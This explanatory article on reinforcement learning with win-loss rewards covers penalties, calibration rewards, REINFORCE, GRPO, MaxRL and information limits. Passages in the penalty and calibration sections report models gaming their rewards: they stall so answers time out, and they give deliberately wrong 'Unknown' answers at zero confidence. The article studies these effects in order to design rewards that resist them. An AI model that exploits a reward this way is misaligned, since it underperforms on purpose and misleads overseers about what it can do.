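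The likely cause is the timeout problem described above. Running out of tokens earned 0, the same as saying "I don't know", so with L = 1 it had a higher expected reward than answering did whenever p was below 50%. A model that stops finishing its answers also has fewer successes to learn from.

Chen and Li study this feedback in a simplified mathematical model with two quantities, the chance of making an attempt and the chance that an attempt is correct. In one of their examples, the penalty is 1 and 20% of attempts are correct at the start. An agent that initially attempts half the problems eventually solves them all. An agent that initially attempts a quarter gradually stops trying, and its accuracy never gets above about 31%. Without a penalty, both agents recover.

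This helps to explain why the two studies disagree. In the puzzle experiments, an answer that exceeded the token limit received half the penalty of a wrong one, so the model could not avoid a penalty by stalling. The competition mathematics model could also solve most of its problems, which put it above the threshold for a penalty of 1. Because the studies used different models and problems, it is unclear how much each difference mattered. Chen and Li also ran each penalised version only once, for 50 updates. Their result applies to a model that often fails, works under a tight limit and receives no penalty for not finishing.

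They recommend training with 1 and 0, then deciding separately which answers to show the user. Their filter withholds an answer if the model gave low probabilities to too many of its words. They set the cutoff using problems with known solutions. On the 500 test problems, the filtered model gave 33.9% correct and 7.1% wrong answers, better than the penalised model on both counts. But on the harder problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, a penalised model with the same kind of filter kept four percentage points more correct answers than the recommended method.

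### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty builds one threshold into the model, although a student and a doctor may need different ones. If the model states how confident it is, each user can decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

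R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade probability forecasts. The reward for a wrong answer falls as the confidence q rises, from 0 at q = 0 to −1 at q = 1.

If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, which earns p² on average. At p = 0.8, this is 0.64, while claiming certainty earns 0.60. Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

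Unlike the 0/1 reward, this reward gives more for an improvement on easy questions than for an equal improvement on hard ones. For an honest model, raising accuracy from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have to answer with incomplete evidence. They measured honesty by *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

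| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 0/1 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, 0/1 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A model with 63% accuracy would get an error of 0.37 by always reporting 100% confidence. The 0/1 model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

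The Brier term thus made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Another way to improve calibration is to train a second network to judge the 0/1 model's answers. This gave a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, but it required training and running two large models. The model trained with the Brier term was still very overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

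### Confidence rewards that a model cannot game

Giving calibration too much weight relative to correctness can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a designer multiplies the Brier term by 2 to improve calibration. An honest model now earns p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p, on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and 1/2. On such a question, the model does better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, and earning 0.

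In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Assuming that both functions are smooth, a model cannot gain by lying about its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose exactly when two conditions hold:

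- At every q, f never falls, g never rises, and their slopes satisfy q · f′(q) = −(1 − q) · g′(q).
- As confidence approaches 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition concerns honesty. Raising q slightly brings a gain if the answer is correct and a loss if it is wrong, and under the equation the expected gain and loss balance exactly when q equals the true probability p. The second condition concerns effort. Under honest reporting, the expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). The conditions keep this rate from being negative, so an answer that is more likely to be correct never has a lower expected reward. If the Brier term has weight k, then f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so k can be at most 1.

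The 0/1 reward also passes, but only in a weak sense, because it ignores stated confidence altogether.

Tan and colleagues also show that these rewards are closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a model is tested at many thresholds t, each with the matching penalty t/(1 − t), and answers only when its stated confidence q is above t. Any weighted sum of its scores satisfies both conditions. If the weight at threshold t is 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns 2q − q² in total and a wrong one earns −q², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training with this reward is like training with every penalty at once, with more weight on the smaller ones.

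Tan and colleagues tested the theory on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. These are the accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with missing evidence.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier term with weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term with weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

As predicted, the double weight did the most relative damage on hard questions. On one set of mathematics problems, it drove accuracy almost to zero, and the researchers saw models answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On another set it made hardly any difference, so models do not always learn to exploit the loophole. Meeting the two conditions does not guarantee good results either. On the first set, a different reward that satisfies both conditions cut accuracy on the easy problems from 53% to 33%. Training may not produce the behaviour that, according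 to the theory, earns the most reward.

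## Turning one win or loss into a change in behaviour

A neural network improves through small changes to its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. When it imitates labelled examples, the error varies smoothly with the parameters, so calculus gives the direction of each change. This does not work directly on a win or loss, such as a test suite's pass or fail, because the result jumps between two values. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, instead uses recorded wins and losses to estimate how the probability of winning, which does vary smoothly, changes with the parameters.

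### From the success rate to a gradient

Let P(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces the attempt τ. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the success rate is the total probability of all winning attempts:

p = Σ P(τ) · R(τ)

The *gradient* ∇p lists, for each parameter, how fast p rises as that parameter rises. The result R(τ) of a given attempt does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

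∇p = Σ ∇P(τ) · R(τ)

This sum covers every possible attempt, which is far too many to try. As Davis and Recht explain, the way round this is a rule from calculus, ∇log P = ∇P / P. Replacing ∇P(τ) with P(τ) · ∇log P(τ) gives

∇p = Σ P(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log P(τ) = E[R(τ) · ∇log P(τ)]

The right-hand side is an average over attempts that the agent makes anyway. So the agent plays, computes the direction ∇log P(τ) that would make this attempt more likely, multiplies it by the reward and moves the parameters slightly in the resulting direction. With rewards of 1 and 0, a loss leaves the parameters unchanged, and the update amounts to supervised learning on the agent's own successes.

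The agent needs no model of its opponent. P(τ) is a product of probabilities, some for the agent's actions and some for the opponent's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the opponent's terms drop out because they do not depend on the agent's parameters:

∇log P(τ) = ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + …

### Why a bad move in a won game gets credit

The same reward multiplies every term in this sum, so a win reinforces every action in the attempt, including the mistakes. Working out which actions deserve the credit is the *credit assignment* problem, and REINFORCE relies on averaging over many attempts to solve it.

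In the counter game with five counters on the table, suppose only the untrained agent's opening move can change. The agent wins 3/4 of games against the random opponent when it opens with two counters, and 3/8 when it opens with one. If y is the probability that it opens with two, its probability of winning is p = ¾y + ⅜(1 − y), so the true gradient of p with respect to y is 3/8.

REINFORCE has to estimate that number from game results. At y = ½, ∇log π is 1/y = +2 after opening with two and −1/(1 − y) = −2 after opening with one. Here are 80 typical games.

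| Opening move | Games | Wins | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take two | 40 | 30 | 30 · (+2) = +60 |
| Take one | 40 | 15 | 15 · (−2) = −30 |

The total is +30, or 3/8 per game, which is exactly right. Fifteen of the games pushed the agent towards the weaker opening, but thirty pushed it the other way.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* proves a similar result for reasoning. Let c be the share of a model's attempts that use sound reasoning, and let α and β be the probabilities that sound and unsound reasoning, respectively, reach the correct answer. Under GRPO, the average push towards a sound attempt is proportional to (1 − c)(α − β). This is positive if α is greater than β, even though some unsound attempts earn the full reward. The paper assumes that α is greater, on the grounds that pretraining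 gives models some grasp of logic. If a shortcut reaches the correct answer more often than sound reasoning does, the push is negative and training favours the shortcut.

Averaging is slow when attempts are long. Each step adds a random term to ∇log P(τ), and because each term averages zero given what came before, their variances add up. If every step adds about the same variance, the estimate from a 1,000-token answer has 100 times the variance of the estimate from a 10-token answer, and the agent needs about 100 times as many attempts for the same precision. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that most of the thousands of terms in a language model's attempt have nothing to do with the reward.

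### Baselines and value functions

The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b from the reward:

∇p = E[(R(τ) − b) · ∇log P(τ)]

Subtracting b doesn't change the gradient on average. The subtracted part averages to b · Σ ∇P(τ), which is zero because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. This holds as long as b does not depend on the attempt being scored.

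The difference R − b is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the attempt went than expected. A natural choice for b is the success rate p, which is 9/16 in the counter game, so a win now counts as +7/16 and a loss as −9/16. Losses now contribute to the update too, and the variance of the estimate from one game falls from 2.11 to 0.84.

The success rate is the best baseline only if wins and losses move the parameters about equally. In general, the best baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to attempts with a larger ∇log P(τ). Decugis and her co-authors note that a language model's failed answers are often longer than its correct ones, so the success rate can differ from the best baseline.

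A single baseline reduces the noise but still gives every move in a game the same credit. A value function can do better by supplying a different baseline for each position. Suppose the agent opens badly by taking one counter, and both players then keep taking one until the agent takes the last. On the agent's three turns there are five, three and one counters left, and the untrained policy's chances of winning are 9/16, 1/4 and 1.

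| Agent's move | Credit with one baseline | Credit with a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one of five | +7/16 | 1/4 − 9/16 = −5/16 |
| Takes one of three | +7/16 | 1 − 1/4 = +12/16 |
| Takes the last one | +7/16 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The value function lowers the probability of the weak opening even though the agent won. The three changes in value also add up to 7/16, the win's advantage over the starting value. (Some of the credit still reflects luck, since the opponent's replies affect the changes too.)

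In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the advantage of each action, under any policy, can serve as a step-by-step reward without changing which policy is best. Using the chance of winning as the reward for each step lacks this guarantee. A position may have a low chance of winning only because the current policy plays it badly, and an agent rewarded with that chance at each step may avoid the position.

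However, the agent has to learn the values, and its estimates contain errors. For language models, learning the values also takes a lot of computation. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that early chatbot training made popular, uses a second large language model as its value function and updates it throughout training.

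### Working GRPO by hand

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the value function. DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath work in 2024. The model makes G attempts at the same question, and each attempt's advantage is

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and two answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation of these 0/1 rewards is √(0.25 · 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so GRPO gives the first word of a proof as much credit as the key step.

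With rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the mean would be −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866. The advantages would again be +1.73 and −0.58, so the gap between the two rewards does not matter here.

If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The chance that all G attempts succeed is p^G, and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance that a group carries no signal is

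p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | No signal with 8 attempts | No signal with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, observe that the loss of signal is mostly harmless near p = 1, where the model has little left to learn, but serious near p = 0. They found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned no reward on 41.7% of the questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and 79.2% of those in a harder set called DAPO-MATH. After one pass of GRPO through the data, the shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

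A group whose advantages are all zero may still change the model, because many versions of GRPO include a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and only this penalty is left. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the penalty can make a model unlearn progress on hard questions.

### Maximising p or maximising log p

An algorithm also has to divide its effort between easy and hard tasks. Instead of the average success rate, it can maximise the average of log p, whose gradient is

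∇log p = ∇p / p

A task that the model solves 1% of the time then gets 100 times the weight it would get under plain p. Every doubling of the success rate counts the same, so going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%.

This table shows the weight on ∇p for each objective, assuming many attempts at each task. GRPO's weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

| Objective | Weight | At p = 1% | At p = 50% | At p = 99% |
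|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1 |

*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) sets out to remove GRPO's extra weight on tasks that the model has nearly mastered.

Under the plain objective, hard tasks affect the update less than the constant weight suggests, because ∇p itself shrinks as successes become rare. Decugis and her co-authors show that ∇p equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average direction of the successful attempts and that of the failed ones. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 50% but only about 0.01 at p = 1%. Multiplying by 1/p changes these values to 0.5 and 0.99.

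Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that log p is the principled choice. Supervised classifiers already maximise the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and in their view reinforcement learning maximises p only because nobody could differentiate through the sampling. They use the expansion

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

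where pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, which is ∇p.

Their method, MaxRL, changes one line of code. Dividing E[R · ∇log P] by the success probability p gives the average of ∇log P over successful attempts alone, so MaxRL divides by the number of successes rather than by the number of attempts, as in REINFORCE. With a baseline, the advantage becomes (reward − mean)/mean. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer gets +3 and each wrong one gets −1.

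Davis and Recht doubt the theoretical case for maximising log p. They argue that it no longer has a natural interpretation as maximum likelihood when a question has several correct answers. They compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

Maximising log p worked better in the experiments when successes started out rare. Tajwar and colleagues first trained an image classifier on ImageNet by rewarding it for guessing the correct label. Here they could also maximise log p exactly, with ordinary supervised training. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL came close to supervised training as the number of guesses grew.

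They then trained a small network on a million different mazes. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other attempts as its baseline. MaxRL with 16 attempts also did better than GRPO with 128.

MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear when a small language model trained repeatedly on one fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after around 30 passes and ended with higher accuracy. On harder mathematics with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL's accuracy on a single attempt was similar to or better than GRPO's. When a perfect checker could pick out a correct answer from many attempts, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to do equally well.

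If every attempt in a group fails, though, no weighting can extract a signal from it. *SERA* (2026) calculates that with N attempts per task, practical MaxRL gives only a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1) of the gradient of log p. With 8 attempts, this fraction is 99% at p = 50% but 7% at p = 1%. The paper proposes keeping the total number of attempts the same but using more of them on the hard tasks.

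A large weight on rare successes also multiplies their noise. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) studies weights of the form 1/p^γ, where p is the probability of success. Setting γ = 0 corresponds to maximizing p itself, and γ = 1 to maximizing log p. He finds that no value of γ is always best, because the choice depends on how developers will measure success, how readily each task improves and how noisy the estimates are.

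Decugis and her colleagues at Meta reached a similar conclusion by experiment, with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. In competitive programming, the weightings that produced the largest updates on tasks with success rates between 25% and 40% gave the highest chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts. With plain p, updates are largest at a success rate of 50%, while with log p they are largest near zero. Because success rates rise during training, the team also built a method that shifts the point of largest updates as the average success rate changes, and it beat the best fixed weightings.

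In the software-engineering runs, the success rate rose from 44% to 74% on the tasks used for training and from 44% to 77% on tasks the model had never seen. This suggests that most of the improvement on any one task comes from training on other tasks, and that the task's own weight matters less.

The same idea extends to graded rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats a score between 0 and 1 as a series of win-loss results, one for each threshold the score could exceed, and maximises the average log-probability of exceeding them. With 0/1 rewards, this is the same as maximising log p. The method learned to solve mazes starting from a success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximise the average reward failed. When the task was to make programs run faster, GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program.

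### Is a reward at the end worse than one at every step?

A teacher who marks each line of a proof gives more information than one who marks only the result. The disadvantage of seeing only the result depends on how the steps combine. Several theorems measure this disadvantage by the number of attempts a learner needs. In these theorems, H is the number of steps in an attempt, and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. Most of the theorems apply to specially designed algorithms, so they do not show how well REINFORCE or GRPO would do.

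Jia and colleagues study *offline* learning, where the learner has a fixed collection of past attempts. Each attempt has a hidden reward at every step, but the learner sees only the total. It can estimate the hidden rewards by finding values whose sums best match the recorded totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from many receipts that show only totals. Any method designed for step-by-step rewards can then use the estimates. The theorem shows that this requires at most a polynomial factor in H more data than learning from step-by-step rewards, so that factor does not grow exponentially as attempts get longer.

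The result depends on two main assumptions. The true step rewards must be among the candidates the learner considers, and the data must cover the states and actions of every policy the learner might choose, not just those of the best one. Without that coverage, a bad policy could look good because the estimated rewards are wrong where data are missing. Covering states and actions is a much weaker requirement than covering the complete attempts those policies would make. For a language model, however, the two requirements are equivalent, because the last state and action together contain the complete answer.

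In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (June 2026) worked out how much more data a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each attempt. Their method is cautious about actions that the data cover poorly, so the data need to cover only the states and actions of the best policy. With up to one point available at each step, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, a factor of H more than it needs with a reward at every step under otherwise similar assumptions. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor, even if the environment involves no chance and offers only two actions.

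These results require the total to be a sum over the steps. In many win-loss tasks, however, a single mistake spoils the result. Ren and Xie prove that if an attempt succeeds only when all H steps do, an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts. For example, if a lock has 20 two-position switches that must all be set correctly, random settings open it about once in a million attempts, and a failure reveals only that at least one switch was wrong. Feedback on each switch would reveal the combination in one attempt.

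If the state also recorded whether every switch so far is correct, the lock's reward could be written as a sum in which only the last step earns a reward. But random data would almost never contain the state in which 19 switches are correct, so the coverage assumption would fail instead.

An *online* learner chooses its own attempts, so it can look for informative ones. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about C · H³/ε² attempts, times a factor for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. C measures how hard it is for one dataset to cover everything the possible policies might do. The learner's candidate functions must include the true rewards and values, as well as the result of working backward one step from any candidate value function. The learner has to estimate rewards and values together, because an agent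 that first fits the rewards and then explores may get stuck making attempts from which it learns nothing.

The same paper constructs a two-step problem in which learning is much harder from the total reward alone, even though the learner already knows how actions lead to states. The reward at each step depends on a weighted sum of d features, passed through a fixed curve. About d²/ε² attempts are enough when the learner sees the reward at each step, but the number grows exponentially with d when it sees only the total, because the total can hide the simple form of the reward function. Long attempts are therefore not the only source of difficulty. This is consistent with the paper's positive result, because C can be enormous.

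All these comparisons assume that the step-by-step rewards are correct. Developers often get them from a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge each step of an answer. Agrawal and colleagues found that one such model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems, but that it gave low scores to many correct solutions on DAPO-MATH. When they trained a language model directly on combined step scores, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat. They had more success when they used step scores only for groups in which every answer was wrong, and used the checker's results for all other groups.

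## Measuring how much one win or loss can teach

The lock with 20 switches has about a million possible settings, and identifying the right one takes 20 bits of information, one per switch. A *bit* is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Each attempt also gets a yes or a no, but the answer is almost always no, so a random attempt provides only about 0.00002 bits on average.

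Information theory measures an outcome by how surprising it is. If the success rate is p, a win carries −log₂ p bits and a loss carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the *entropy* of the result:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the most information that one win-loss reward can give a learner on average. In supervised learning, the learner sees the right answer instead, which carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that answer.

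| p | Bits from a win or loss | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

When the probability of winning is p = 0.01, a win provides 6.6 bits of information, as much as seeing the answer. But it takes about 100 attempts to get a win, and each loss provides only 0.014 bits.

The top row compares an average with a single case, which is why it seems to favour the win-loss reward. The model gives one answer a 99% probability, and seeing that answer provides 0.014 bits. In the other 1% of cases, the right answer is one the model thought unlikely, and seeing it provides at least 6.6 bits. If the model's probabilities are accurate, seeing the answer provides at least 0.081 bits on average. A learner always gets at least as much information from seeing the answer as from seeing the result, because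 anyone who knows the answer can work out the result.

### Why even odds carry the most

H(p) peaks at p = 0.5, and a model that starts with rare successes may spend most of its training far from that point. Suppose each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same compute, an assumption borrowed from the power laws that describe pretraining. Raising the rate from 0.00001 to 1 then takes five equal steps. During the first four, the success rate is at most 10% and each result gives less than half a bit of information. On this argument, pretraining has to raise the success rate before win-loss rewards can teach the model much, and the tasks should get harder as the model improves. This happens automatically in self-play, because an equal opponent keeps the odds near even.

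*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) tested whether it is better to train on problems the model solves about half the time, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a number puzzle called Countdown. The method predicts the model's success rate on each puzzle and picks puzzles near a target rate. A target of 0.5 worked better than 0.3, which selected too many puzzles that the model always failed, and better than 0.7, which selected too many that it always solved.

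That result fits the entropy argument, but it also fits others. In a simplified model of GRPO with a perfect checker, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a speed of improvement proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Like entropy, this peaks at even odds, but it falls off much faster. At p = 1%, a result carries about a twelfth of the information it carries at 50%, while improvement is about 127 times slower. Even odds are not always the best target either. Decugis and her colleagues got their best results in competitive programming by emphasising success rates between 25% and 40%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds that problems in the same band of difficulty can lead to very different learning, even when their results have equal entropy.

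### Less than one bit per 10,000 tokens

A language model may write thousands of tokens before it gets its one result. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares this with pretraining, where the model tries to predict each token of text and then gets the right answer. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is predictable, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides GPT-4's rough storage capacity of 3 × 10¹³ bits by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

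DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. A win or loss after more than 10,000 tokens supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining does. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour and a half uses a million tokens, so a win or loss would supply less than one bit per million tokens.

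Those figures assume a full bit per attempt. Ord notes that attempts teach even less when developers want reliability above 99%, because a model that nearly always succeeds learns little from another success. A graded reward could provide more information, up to 32 bits for a 32-bit number, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from one.

Ord also warns that a ceiling on information does not show how much a model learns, and that some bits are more useful than others. One comparison suggests that training speed does not rise in proportion to the amount of information. *SRPO* (2026) contrasts win-loss rewards with distillation, in which a teacher model's probabilities provide a signal at every token. Distillation should then supply thousands of times more information from an attempt with thousands of tokens, but the paper puts the reduction in training steps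 at a factor of 10 to 100.

### Does low information explain slow scaling?

In a second analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared using compute for more reinforcement learning with using it for more *inference*, which here means letting the finished model write longer answers.

Most of the data come from OpenAI's launch charts. On AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. Both trends are roughly straight lines when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more compute. A later chart shows a similar trend, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute across o1 and o3. o3 had about ten times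 as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to match its score.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. Epoch AI cites a smaller-scale study in which a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Doubling the slope of o1's training curve would reduce the figure from 10,000 to 100.

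Ord writes that the slow scaling "fits with the extreme information inefficiency of RL training". But if every unit of training compute supplied 30,000 times less information, the curve would shift along the logarithmic axis and keep its slope. For the curve to flatten, the information per unit of compute has to keep falling as training goes on.

Longer answers could be one reason that reinforcement learning gains less from extra compute than pretraining does. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, the average answer grew roughly steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the attempts. If accuracy also rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of compute halves.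 This would explain only part of the gap that Ord sees with pretraining, where a 100-fold increase in compute improves results as much as a million-fold increase does in reinforcement learning, which makes the slope three times as steep.

### Few bits, aimed at the task

A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning can take a language model from rare success at a task to near mastery, which would be surprising if only the number of bits in the reward mattered. One explanation is that a win or loss carries information only about success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is about wording and facts that are irrelevant to it.

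The other explanation is that a pretrained model can already read the question and attempt an answer, so a small change may be enough. An agent trained on Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from the reward, including how to interpret the screen, and it needed enormous amounts of play.

The best evidence for a small change comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained only a few added numbers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Fixed matrices spread those numbers across the network.

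| Numbers trained | GRPO with a win-loss reward | Supervised learning on solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 trained numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The training run included about 90,000 attempts, so even the small amount of information in the rewards was far more than those numbers could hold.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to how easily a learner can separate signal from noise. Across many attempts, the features that matter correlate with reward and the rest average out. A worked solution doesn't mark which features matter, so the supervised model has to store the solution's phrasing along with its logic.

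The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much reasoning the model learned. The untrained model scored 88% under a different test procedure in the same paper, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% without training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers, and 55.2% after training the whole network. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement that full training did.

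Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used a bit count to predict that even a small LoRA could match full training in reinforcement learning. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If each attempt provides at most one bit, a run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yields at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as full training did. By the same count, the whole of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training yielded at most 5.3 million bits.

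*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compressed the results of training with verifiable rewards about 14,800-fold and kept 84–97% of the trained models' accuracy. This shows that the final change from training is small, but it does not show how efficiently the rewards produced that change, because the compressed models learned from a teacher's token probabilities.

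Even well-aimed bits leave the credit assignment problem, so the learner still needs many attempts to average out the noise.

### What the bound limits

A single win or loss adds at most one bit of information to an update, even if the update changes billions of parameters. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the model has just written an answer. REINFORCE then either takes a step along ∇log P(τ) or leaves the parameters unchanged. This gradient can be computed before anyone checks the answer, so the result determines only whether the step is applied.

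In symbols, let K be the checker's answer key, g the update, and I(X; Y) the information that X gives about Y. If the attempt contains nothing from outside the model, then

I(g; K) ≤ I(τ, R; K) = I(R; K | τ) ≤ 1 bit

The first step holds because the learner computes g from the attempt and the result, and no calculation can add information about the key. The second step holds because the attempt alone contains no new information about the key.

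Several attempts at one question can also give the learner less than one bit of information each. If eight attempts produce three different final answers and only one answer can be right, the checker can mark one of the three correct or reject them all. Those four possible outcomes provide at most 2 bits in total for the eight attempts.

The bound does not cover what the agent observes during an attempt. An agent working on a computer sees error messages and file contents, and a game-playing agent sees its opponent's replies. These observations can hold far more than one bit of information, which a learner could use if it also trained on predicting them. Plain REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward discards all the observations from a failed attempt.

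The bound also does not limit how much accuracy can improve. The best move in the counter game follows from the rules, so a player who knows the rules could work it out without playing. Similarly, an arithmetic question determines its answer, but the model lacks a reliable way to compute it.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) assigned rewards at random, so the rewards carried zero bits about which answers were correct. They trained an early version of the 7-billion-parameter open model OLMo-2 on made-up arithmetic problems. The model started at 13.5% accuracy, and four of eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%. Choosing the best of the eight runs by test score would add at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

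The prompt seems to supply some of the information that the reward lacks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, accuracy never went above 23%.

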